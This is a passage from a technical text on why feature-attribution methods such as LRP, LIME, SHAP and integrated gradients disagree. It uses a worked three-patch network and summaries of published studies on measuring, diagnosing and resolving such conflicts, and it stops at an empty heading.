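Scores on all of these measures need to be compared with the level expected by chance. For two random orders of d regions, the expected feature agreement is k/d and the expected rank agreement is 1/d. The expected rank correlation is zero, but with only three regions, half of all random pairs of orders have a correlation of 0.5 or more.

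### How often popular methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They did not test LRP. The results for gradient times input give some indication of how LRP-0 would compare, but not of how LRP-α1β0 or a composite would.

On images, they used a ResNet-18 and 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely:

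| Measure | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |

This is a mild test because both methods fit a linear model to masked copies of the image, and a typical image has only a few regions to rank. The superpixels came from the data set's own object outlines, which leave most of the background as a single region.

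Krishna and colleagues compared the gradient-based methods pixel by pixel and found hardly any agreement. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, for instance, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Pixel-by-pixel comparison gives a low score to two heatmaps that mark the same ear but put the bright dots in slightly different places. The researchers also suspect that region size affects the result. They did not compare LIME with the gradient methods on images, so their image results don't measure how far a LIME map differs from a backpropagated one.

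The results for tables and text cover all 15 pairs of methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a table that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it could not fall below 0.6, because the researchers compared the top five of seven features and any two such lists share at least three. Lists chosen at random would score 0.71 on average.

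On news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. Agreement was higher on images, which again suggests that methods agree more easily when they rank only a few large regions.

In the COMPAS experiments, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This held for both logistic regression and the neural network. Logistic regression is linear before its output becomes a probability, so there is little doubt about how it works. The methods disagree there because a weight is different from a contribution, as in the example of the two investments.

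Koenen and Wright, whose study of tabular data includes LRP, reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS. They also compared the methods' scores for a single feature across many people, and found that methods other than the plain gradient ones correlated highly. For example, if one method scores a feature by its value and another by its value minus the average, the two scores correlate perfectly across people, but the methods may rank the feature differently for any one person.

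That comparison works for images only when the same position shows the same thing in every image, as in aligned brain scans. In ordinary photographs, the top left corner may show sky in one and a wall in another.

### What people do when explanations conflict

Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. A separate online study asked 25 researchers and engineers what they do when explanations disagree.

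Each participant saw five pairs of explanations, with each pair explaining one COMPAS prediction. For each pair of methods, the researchers chose the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Although this selection favored agreement, participants said in 68% of their responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

Participants who saw a disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fit their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favors the explanation that seems more plausible, and the researchers had not told participants which one was more faithful.

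Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven followed a personal rule, such as using their favorite method or the best-documented software, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two mentioned measuring faithfulness. The paper's often-repeated figure that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do therefore represents 12 of these 14 people. The figure is useful for describing common habits, but the sample is too small to give a good estimate of how widespread they are.

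### Separating three sources of variation

Two heatmaps of the same image can differ because they come from different methods, different settings or random seeds of one method, or different networks. A fair comparison changes only one of these at a time.

| Keep fixed | Change | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Network, LIME settings | Random masks | Sampling noise |
| Network, method | Fill, kernel width or LRP rule | Dependence on settings |
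| Network, class, regions | LRP or LIME | Difference between methods |
| Method, settings, regions, masks | Network | Difference between networks |

Sampling noise limits how well two explanations can agree. If two explanations would be identical without noise and their noise is independent, the expected correlation between them is about √(r_A × r_B), where r_A is the correlation between repeated runs of the first and r_B is the same for the second. LRP has no random step, so its repeated runs correlate at 1. If repeated LIME runs correlate at 0.64, the highest correlation one can expect between LIME and LRP is about 0.8.

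Different settings of the same method also need to be compared, because in the small network LIME's settings determine which LRP rule it agrees with. LIME with a narrow kernel and gray fill ranks the patches 2, 1, 3, the same as LRP-α1β0. With equal weights and a half-bright fill, it ranks them 1, 2, 3, the same as LRP-0. The rank correlation between these two LIME explanations is only 0.5. A single figure for the agreement between LRP and LIME would therefore be hard to interpret without the settings.

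### Different methods on the same image network

The large benchmarks that include both LRP and LIME score each method separately. Two methods can get the same deletion score with quite different heatmaps, so these scores don't measure agreement. Studies that compare LRP or LIME directly with another method give a better idea of how far explanations agree.

Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with integrated gradients on networks for photographs, using the same superpixels for both methods. Their Jaccard indices correspond to a feature agreement of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

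Two removal methods can also disagree. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) compared LIME with pixel masking, which blanks out squares of three sizes around each pixel, one square at a time. Both methods explained the combined prediction of 60 networks for a small sample of images. LIME's surrogates reached an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, yet the two methods' heatmaps correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. The methods removed different regions and filled them differently, and LIME removed many regions at once, so the study can't show which difference mattered most.

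For LRP, the closest comparisons come from studies of brain scans. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019) compares LRP with guided backpropagation on a network that detects Alzheimer's disease. According to the paper, only LRP shows what in a patient's scan counts as evidence for the disease, while guided backpropagation shows how the network's output responds to small changes in the scan. Some disagreement is therefore expected even if both heatmaps are correct.

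The review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes another comparison, which measured the distance between methods' average heatmaps. Two gradient methods produced similar heatmaps, while masking whole brain areas produced one that differed from all the others. The researchers concluded that nobody should trust a single attribution map. That is sensible, but the agreement between the two gradient methods is weak evidence that either is right, because closely related methods can make the same mistake.

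Several direct comparisons of LIME and Grad-CAM measure which one people prefer or which one finds an object:

- Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, explained a network that recognizes LEGO bricks. When asked which method inspired more trust, 80% of respondents chose Grad-CAM, although the researchers recommend using both.
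- *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* reports ratings of both methods on chest X-rays and CT scans. Twenty participants rated Grad-CAM's usefulness at 3 or more out of 5, and six rated it lower.
- *Relevance maps* compares heatmaps with experts' outlines of brain tumors. The Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect overlap and 0 for none, was 0.11 for Grad-CAM and 0.06 for LIME.

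None of these results measures how far the two methods agree. Two heatmaps that both miss a tumor may mark the same wrong place or opposite sides of the brain. The ratings and the overlap with experts' outlines are evidence only of plausibility.

### The same network design trained again

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so repeating it produces a different network with similar accuracy. In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) trained an Alzheimer's network ten times and explained each version with LRP, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and occlusion.

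For every method, the average heatmaps differed significantly between runs. LRP and guided backpropagation were the most consistent, both in the distance between heatmaps and in the brain regions they ranked highest. According to *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), the distances were about ten times as large for occlusion as for the other three methods, partly because occlusion marks a larger area.

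Consistent heatmaps across networks don't necessarily mean that a method is good, because a method that mostly reproduces the input scan would also give very similar heatmaps across ten training runs. A randomization test of the same heatmaps would make the comparison more convincing.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks repeatedly on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, changing only the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate, which sets how many neurons training randomly switches off. They explained the networks with SHAP and integrated gradients. To compare two networks, they trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation which network it belonged to:

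consistency = 1 − average of 2 × |classifier accuracy − 0.5|

Consistency is 100% if the classifier can only guess and 0% if it is always right. The deep networks averaged about 33%, compared with 94% for support vector machines, an older type of model whose training depends much less on chance.

These numbers show that retraining detectably changes the explanations, but not that the explanations highlight different regions. Suppose one network always gives three patches 4, 3 and −3 and another always gives them 4.1, 3 and −3. A classifier could learn to tell the two networks' explanations apart perfectly, so their consistency would be 0, even though the patches have the same ranks and signs in both. Watson and colleagues also measured the classifier's accuracy on its own training data, which can reflect differences it memorized.

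*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) reports that 62 of 75 studies did not check how robust their explanations were. It also cites evidence that retraining the same network design can change explanations markedly. In one study that did check robustness, heatmaps from networks trained on two similar collections of brain scans correlated at 0.59.

### Different networks that predict equally well

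Networks of different designs can reach the same prediction from different evidence, and their explanations should then disagree. Suppose another network gives the three-patch image a score of 4x3. It scores the image 111 as 4, as the original network does. LRP and LIME both assign the three patches 0, 0 and 4 for this network. For the original network, they assign patch 3 a negative value, except under rules such as LRP-α1β0. Both sets of explanations can be faithful because they describe different networks.

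This also happens in practice, as with Lapuschkin and colleagues' two horse classifiers, only one of which relied on the copyright tag.

In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) compared three networks that detect lung cancer in CT scans: a small convolutional network, a ResNet-50 and a transformer. The networks' predicted probabilities correlated at 0.99 or more, but their LIME explanations correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. LIME used the same superpixels for all three networks, so differences in segmentation can't explain the low correlation.

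Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reached their diagnoses through fundamentally different visual reasoning. They may be right, but the study does not report how well repeated LIME runs agree for the same network. If two runs with different masks correlated at only 0.3, most of the disagreement between the networks could be sampling noise. The high correlation between predictions is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because confident two-class classifiers give probabilities near 0 or 1 for most scans. The transformer was also slightly less accurate than the ResNet-50, at 93.75% compared with 98.61%.

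Re Depaolini and Hasson's April 2026 study has a better reference for noise. They trained networks to predict people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated pictures were, using 1,367 images that 25 people had rated. They took six existing image networks, kept their layers fixed, and trained a small new output network on top of each. They did this ten times per design, with different random seeds and data splits.

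| Network | Correlation with human ratings | Grad-CAM agreement between versions | LIME agreement between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The explanations agreed well within each design but generally weakly between designs, even when the networks predicted the ratings equally well, as Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 did. Grad-CAM maps agreed moderately among the four networks other than the VGGs. LIME maps agreed less, and correlations between pixel-masking maps were near zero, except between the two VGG networks, where the correlation was 0.35.

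LIME's maps agreed closely within each design, so its random masks are unlikely to have caused the low agreement between designs. The researchers also averaged the ten LIME maps for each design before comparing designs, which reduces noise further. But the gap between the two kinds of agreement is probably larger than it would be if they had retrained whole networks, because they kept most layers fixed and the ten versions of each design therefore shared nearly all of their features.

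LIME also fit some networks poorly. Its average R² was about 0.6 at best and about 0.43 for ResNet152 and EfficientNetB3, so its maps describe those networks only roughly.

The study provides separate evidence that the networks used different information. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84. After the researchers removed the part of the authenticity ratings that quality could predict, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with what remained, compared with 0.24 for Barlow Twins. This is a good reason to expect the VGG heatmaps to differ from the others.

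Disagreement between networks is therefore not evidence against LIME or LRP as explanations of each network, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from a heatmap what people notice in a picture or which tissue shows a disease. In psychology, Re Depaolini and Hasson similarly regard such explanations as weak evidence of how people make judgments.

In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) explained the predictions of more than 80 networks with LIME and SmoothGrad, then combined the different networks' heatmaps for each picture into a consensus. More accurate networks tended to have explanations closer to the consensus. With LIME, the correlation between closeness and accuracy was 0.81 across 81 networks on general photographs and 0.91 across 85 networks on bird pictures. On the bird pictures, the consensus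 also matched the bird's outline better than any single network's heatmap did.

Their LIME consensus squares the coefficients before combining them, so it shows where the evidence was but not whether it counted for or against the class. Each network is also compared with a consensus that includes its own explanations, though changing the committee of networks made little difference. Across 20 random committees, the scores of 16 ResNets had an average correlation of 0.96 with the original scores.

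A heatmap close to the consensus may be unfaithful to its own network. If one network relied on a copyright tag and 80 others recognized the horse, a faithful heatmap of the first network would be far from the consensus. Replacing that heatmap with the consensus would hide the flaw from anyone checking the network.

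## Finding the cause of a disagreement and deciding what to report

When two explanations of the same prediction conflict, the most direct way to find the cause is to change one setting at a time until they agree. In the three-patch network, LRP-0 gives the patches of the image 111 relevances of 4, 3 and −3, while LIME with equally weighted masks gives them 2.5, 2.5 and −1.5. If LIME's masks dim a patch by a fifth instead of turning it gray, the neuron h1 stays active under every mask and the network behaves like a linear model. LIME's coefficients then become 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6, which are exactly a fifth of the LRP-0 relevances.

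The two methods therefore disagree because they consider changes of different sizes. LRP-0 describes the effect of small changes, while LIME grays out patches, which switches h1 off under some masks. The procedure is the same for a photograph, but the result is rarely this clear.

### The causes, in the order to check them

The result of a check means little until the earlier checks are settled. For example, comparing kernel widths is pointless if the two explanations are for different outputs. Each row below changes only one thing.

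| Cause | One explanation (patches 1, 2, 3) | The other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | LIME, logit of the first class: 2.5, 2.5, −1.5 | LIME, first logit minus second: 2.5, 0.5, −3.5 |
| Regions | LIME, three patches: 2.5, 2.5, −1.5 | LIME, patches 1 and 3 merged: 1 for the pair, 3 for patch 2 |
| Fill value | LIME, gray: 2.5, 2.5, −1.5 | LIME, half brightness: 1.75, 1.25, −1.25 |
| Neighborhood | LIME, equal weights: 2.5, 2.5, −1.5 | LIME, very narrow kernel: 2, 3, −3 |
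| Interactions | Each patch added alone to a gray image: 4, 3, 1 | Each patch removed alone from 111: 2, 3, −3 |
| Negative evidence | LRP-0: 4, 3, −3 | LRP-α1β0: 1.33, 1.67, 1 |
| Instability | LRP-0, patch 1 just above half brightness: 2, 3, −3 | LRP-0, patch 1 just below half brightness: 0, 1, 1 |

The second class in the first row has the score 2h2. In a two-class network, the probability of the first class depends only on the difference between the two logits. Patch 2 supports both classes, so it ties for the largest weight when LIME explains the first class's logit but gets almost none when LIME explains the difference. A user who sees only the label "LIME, first class" can't tell which output LIME explained.

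**Fill value.** LRP has no fill setting, but its rules still implicitly compare the image with a reference image. In integrated gradients the comparison is explicit, because the user chooses the reference image where the path starts. With an all-gray reference, integrated gradients matches LRP-0. With a reference that contains only patch 3, it gives 1.33, 1.67 and 0, and the first two values match LRP-α1β0. The two LRP rules therefore disagree partly because they imply different reference images.

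Widening or narrowing LIME's kernel shows how much of the disagreement depends on the choice of masked copies. If the ranking changes with the kernel, the network behaves differently near the image than far from it. Dimming the regions slightly, as in the opening example, is a more extreme version of this check.

**Interactions and negative evidence.** The table's two values for the effect of patch 3, 1 and −3, are both correct, so the conflict does not come from an error in either explanation. Raising LRP's γ gradually from 0 shows whether a conflict comes from how LRP treats negative contributions, as it does for patch 3.

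Two methods can disagree because one of the explanations is unstable. LIME gives patches 1 and 2 equal weight, so new random masks can swap their order. LRP has no random step, but a small change in the image can still change LRP-0's relevances abruptly. When patch 1 fades past half brightness, h1 switches off and the relevance of patch 3 changes from −3 to 1, although the score stays at about 2. LRP-α1β0 gives patches 1, 2 and 3 relevances of 0, 1 and 1 both before and after the switch. Explaining a few slightly noisy copies of the image would reveal such an abrupt change.

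*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a July 2026 survey, proposes a similar protocol in four steps. The user first checks that both methods explain the same output over the same features, then compares the methods' references and their definitions of an absent feature. The third step compares each method's result with one from a run of the same method that uses more computation, such as LIME with many more masks. The survey calls the conflict a substantive disagreement only if it remains after all three steps.

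### The view that methods answer different questions

The survey describes most disagreement as harmless. For example, for a score of x1 times x2 with both inputs equal to 1, integrated gradients gives each input half the credit if the reference is (0, 0), but gives all of it to x2 if the reference is (1, 0). Neither result is wrong, because they are computed against different references.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give this view its most precise form. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the network around one input. Each method looks for the model g that minimizes

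average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over random perturbations ξ

Here f is the network, x is the input, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the linear model g matches f on the perturbed input. The methods differ only in how they perturb the input and what g has to match.

| Method | Perturbation | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a trace of noise added | gradient |
| SmoothGrad | noise added | gradient |
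| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | noise added | output |
| Gradient times input | all inputs scaled down very slightly | gradient |
| Integrated gradients | all inputs scaled down by any amount | gradient |
| LIME | random masks, exponential weights | output |
| KernelSHAP | random masks, Shapley weights | output |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time | output |

LRP-0 belongs in the fourth row because it equals gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. No row covers LRP-α1β0 or the composites. Han and colleagues' account therefore explains why LRP-0 and LIME disagree, but not why LRP-α1β0 gives patch 3 a positive value.

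By their "no free lunch" theorem, an explanation that fits well in one neighborhood must fit badly in another, unless the network itself is as simple as the explanation. The unavoidable error is the worst error of the best linear model. In the three-patch network, that model is 1 + 2x1 + 3x2 − x3, which is off by exactly 1 point on each of the eight scores. The linear model behind LRP-0, 4x1 + 3x2 − 3x3, matches six of the eight scores exactly but is off by 4 points on the image with only patch 3.

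The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, because no linear model can have a smaller worst error than the best one. It still matters in practice, because no explanation can be called the best until someone specifies which image changes it should predict the effects of.

Han and colleagues illustrated this on two tabular datasets, one on life expectancy and one on home loans, where the best methods depended on the test. When they set the least important features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input were best at identifying features that hardly mattered. When they added noise to those features instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient were best.

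They recommend methods that can exactly recover the network when it is itself a simple model. For continuous inputs, this criterion favors the gradient and SmoothGrad, which return a linear model's weights, over LIME and gradient times input, which return each weight multiplied by its input. This preference is debatable because a user who asks how the score divides among the pixels needs the product, as in the example of the two investments, and the weights alone don't provide it.

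Koenen and Wright sort neural-network methods into four groups by what they measure:

- The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity to small changes.
- LRP and gradient times input divide the prediction relative to a reference that the method fixes implicitly.
- Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide the difference from a reference that the user chooses.
- Methods based on Shapley values divide the difference from the average prediction.

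Their simulated data show how much methods within the second group can still differ. One variable, centered on zero, adds its value to the outcome, so its contribution should be negative for about half the cases. Gradient times input reproduced this pattern, but the LRP rule that passes on only positive relevance set every negative contribution to zero. Both methods are supposed to divide the same prediction among the variables, so the grouping doesn't remove this conflict.

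*Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes further, stating as a principle that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share their reference, path and kind of perturbation. This principle is too strong. In a linear model with gray encoded as zero, adding each patch alone and removing each patch alone give the same numbers. In the network here, they give 1 and −3 for patch 3 only because the patch interacts with the others. We can infer this interaction from the disagreement once we know exactly how the two explanations differ.

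### The objection that users cannot tell which question was answered

A heatmap does not show which question it was computed to answer. When Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists about conflicting explanations, most either chose by habit or had no way to choose. Telling such users that each explanation is correct for the question it answers does not help them.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes this objection precise in terms of how much a user learns about a model from an explanation, given what the user already knew. According to the paper, common methods are uninformative without assumptions about the model, but become informative if the model is known to be simple or robust.

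The three-patch network shows why users need to know which question an explanation answers. Suppose a user knows that image 111 scores 4 and receives the numbers 2, 3 and −3 for the three patches. If the caption says "loss of score when this patch turns gray", the user can work out that images 011, 101 and 110 score 2, 1 and 7. Without the caption, the numbers could be contributions, gradients or averages over many masks, so the user can't work out these scores.

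This objection seems right, and it applies more to LRP than to LIME. A LIME coefficient estimates a region's average effect over a stated set of masked images, so it can be shown to be wrong. LRP-0 relevances also have a clear meaning in a network without biases, because dividing each one by its pixel's value gives the gradient. An LRP composite is an exact procedure, but nobody can state briefly what a pixel's relevance of 0.2 implies about how the network's output should change, so its users depend more on separate tests. The different-questions view is therefore a good defense only for methods whose question someone can state.

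In pathology, Innani and colleagues match explanation methods to five clinical questions instead of recommending one method for all of them. They also evaluate an explanation's faithfulness separately from its usefulness to a pathologist.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that disagreement between attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable because no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties. It attributes this result to Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, but their theorem is about what a user can infer from one explanation, not disagreement between methods.

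The theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions always satisfy

sum of attributions = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

where the baseline is a reference input or a collection of them. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

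Now suppose the user wants to distinguish two kinds of behavior near the image, such as the score rising or falling as a pixel gets brighter. The user may apply any decision rule, as long as it looks only at the attributions. Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right among all models with the first behavior, and sensitivity is its lowest chance among all models with the second. The theorem states that

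specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for both, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The two assumptions are that the baseline sometimes lies outside the small range of changes the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behavior outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

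The proof builds two models that behave differently near the image but have the same attribution. For example, suppose each model has a single input, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. One model is f(x) = x. The other rises from 0 with a slope of 2 until it reaches 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls with a slope of −2. Both score 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so any complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 in both. But increasing the input slightly raises the first model's score and lowers the second's.

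The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so its failure doesn't show that attributions mislead for typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study the average over models of the form ax^n − x with random a. They prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

#### Do the conditions hold for LRP and LIME?

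| Method | Complete? | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, network without biases | yes, with a zero image as the baseline | yes |
| LRP-0, biases keep their share | no | yes |
| LRP-α1β0 | not in general | no |
| LIME | not in general | yes, without a penalty |

The theorem doesn't apply to the first row because the class of models is too narrow. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the inputs doubles the score, so the network's behavior near the image restricts its behavior farther away. Adding biases makes the class rich enough, but LRP-0 is then no longer complete. Some LRP variants redistribute the biases' share to the inputs, so the input relevances add up to the score. The theorem's definition of completeness instead requires them to add up to the score minus the baseline's score. These totals differ whenever the network gives a blank image a nonzero score.

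The suppressor example, f = x1 − x2 with inputs of 3 and 2, shows that LRP-α1β0 is not linear. LRP-α1β0 assigns 1 and 0 to the inputs, but a complete and linear method with a baseline of zero must assign 3 and −2. LIME recovers such a linear function exactly when fitted without a penalty, but it loses completeness when regions interact. In the three-patch network with equal weights, its coefficients add up to 3.5, while the score of the full image (111) minus the score of the gray image is 4. Bilodeau and colleagues also list LIME among the methods that lack completeness and linearity.

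The theorem therefore does not apply to LRP or LIME as people normally use them. Readers could easily conclude otherwise from the survey, because its table of properties lists LRP as both complete (the relevance adds up to the score) and linear.

A method is not more trustworthy because the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP, integrated gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME on small image networks. They used each method to predict whether brightening a single pixel would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel, and every method performed close to chance. This is weak evidence about LIME on superpixels, because the test fitted one coefficient per pixel from only 100 noisy copies, and even the smallest images had 784 pixels. The gradient's failure is also puzzling, because the paper proves that the gradient succeeds if the changes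 are small enough. Single pixels may matter too little in these networks for the task to be informative.

Their remedy is to query the network directly. If the score can change by at most L per unit of input, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, then n random queries never raise a false alarm and find the effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

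If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 queries find it about 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of inputs, and the paper's estimate for ten pixels under a watermark is about 20,000. Someone who suspects the whole watermark can treat it as one region and replace it with a few different fills. This takes only a few runs and answers a narrower question, which is often the right one to ask.

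### Averaging and voting

Averaging heatmaps from repeated LIME runs with the same settings is sound, because the runs differ only by random error. Averaging is harder to justify when heatmaps from different methods conflict, because it assumes that their differences are also random errors around one correct explanation.

In the three-patch network, the average of LRP-0 and LRP-α1β0 is 2.67, 2.33 and −1. LRP-α2β1 happens to give the same values, so the average is no more neutral than any other rule. Averaging also hides the fact that patch 3 is evidence for the class in one explanation and evidence against it in the other.

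Voting can also give a different result when we add methods that provide no new information. LRP-α1β0 and LIME with a very narrow kernel rank patch 2 first, and LRP-0 ranks patch 1 first, so patch 2 wins by two votes to one. If we add gradient times input and integrated gradients from a gray image, which give exactly the same values as LRP-0 here, patch 1 wins by three votes to two.

In a conference paper from April 2026, Xu and colleagues tested averaging and four voting methods for combining the results of ten explanation methods, which did not include LRP or LIME. They used ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet and three medical collections. The task was to identify the 20 most important square patches.

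Three of the voting methods in the next table appear in two versions. One uses all ten explanations, and the other, the filtered version, uses only the smallest number of top explanations whose rankings fit the assumed pattern of random errors around a common ranking. The scores measure performance after masking the top patches with the data set's average color, and lower scores are better.

| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | Skin images |
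|---|---|---|
| Best single explanation | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Borda count, all ten | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Borda count, filtered | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, all ten | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, filtered | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Schulze method, all ten | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Schulze method, filtered | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Plain averaging did worse than the best single explanation on both collections, and the filtered votes did better. But on a second ImageNet score, based on whether the network's prediction changes, the filtered votes did worse, scoring between 0.37 and 0.43 against 0.34 for the best single explanation (lower is again better). A vote that comes close still has some value, because a user doesn't know in advance which explanation will be best.

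The researchers also tested whether the explanations being combined need to be independent. They trained separate networks on separate parts of the data, explained each one, and found no meaningful difference in the combined result. This doesn't cover near-duplicate methods explaining one network. They also averaged absolute values within each patch before voting, so the vote could not show disagreement about whether a patch counts for or against the class.

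An explanation averaged over several networks may describe the group well, but someone checking one network needs that network's own explanation. When inputs carry overlapping information, equally good networks can rely on different inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this case. For example, if one network relies more on a horse's head and another more on its legs, a single ranking of head and legs must be wrong about one of the networks.

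### Regions where explanations agree

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) look for conditions under which explanations agree, rather than averaging the conflicting ones. They trace disagreement to how methods treat interactions and dependent inputs, and split the possible inputs into regions where these two factors matter as little as possible.

In their example, the score is 3X1X2 + X3 + 2X4, and X2 is either 1 or −1. Averaged over the other inputs, X1's effect is zero because its positive and negative effects cancel. With the other inputs known, its effect is 3X1X2. If we look only at cases with X2 = 1, both calculations give 3X1. The methods disagree about X4 because it tends to be high when X3 is high, and methods that take this into account credit X4 with part of X3's effect. Splitting the data by X3 removes that difference.

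The paper distinguishes a pure effect, where the input acts alone, a full effect, where all the other inputs are present, and the Shapley value, which lies between the two. It proves that any difference between these is a weighted sum of interactions. Splitting the three-patch images by patch 3 gives:

| Images considered | Pure effects | Shapley values | Full effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, patches 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 2.67, 2.67, −1.33 | 2, 3, −3 |
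| Patch 3 gray, patches 1, 2 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Patch 3 present, patches 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |

With patch 3 gray, the network is linear and the explanations no longer conflict. With patch 3 present, the sizes of the scores still differ, but all three calculations rank patch 2 above patch 1. Reporting the two cases separately is more useful than reporting an average, because the reader can see when each ranking holds.

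However, the split has removed patch 3, the most disputed patch, from the explanation. The method is also harder to use on photographs. A split such as "X2 = 1" makes sense when X2 always means the same thing, but the pixel at a given position may show a horse in one picture and sky in the next. LRP doesn't mask inputs, so it falls outside the framework. The idea can still be applied to a single picture. If two explanations conflict, the user can remove a third region suspected of causing the conflict and check whether the conflict goes away.

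### Training the network so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the network instead of the explanations. They train it for both accuracy and agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients. They measure agreement with two correlations, one between the attributions and one between their ranks.

They trained small networks on three tabular datasets. On the California Housing data, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and integrated gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On the Electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

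The likely reason is that the training makes the network more nearly linear. If the gradient at an input equals the average gradient along a path leading to it, the network is close to linear along that path, and the methods disagree less on a linear network. The training helps someone who has not yet chosen a network, since simpler networks are easier to explain. It can't help someone who has to explain a network already in use, because it replaces that network with a different one. Replacing the three-patch network with the linear model 1 + 2x1 + 3x2 − x3 would remove the conflicts between its explanations, but it would also change every score by 1 point.

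Schwarzschild and colleagues say that better agreement between explanation methods doesn't make a model more interpretable, but they suggest that it makes the choice of method matter less. That holds among the methods that agree, but those methods may all have missed the same thing.

### Why agreement is not proof of faithfulness

Two explanations can agree because they share a mistake. LRP-α1β0 and absLRP both give patch 3 a relevance of 1 because they discard its negative contribution to h1, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than either result alone. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on masked copies of the input, so a misleading fill can distort both explanations.

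Agreement is better evidence when the methods could have failed in different ways. If an LRP composite and LIME both highlight a copyright tag, LIME's superpixels can't explain the LRP result, and LRP's rules can't explain LIME's. But a tag that stands out could still lead both methods to highlight it, so adding and removing the tag is needed as a separate test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also cites work showing that models can be built to mislead explanation methods about what they rely on.

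Disagreement limits what a report can claim, even though it doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. The report can make a claim without qualification if it holds under every reasonable setting. Otherwise, it needs to give the setting along with the claim.

### A worked report

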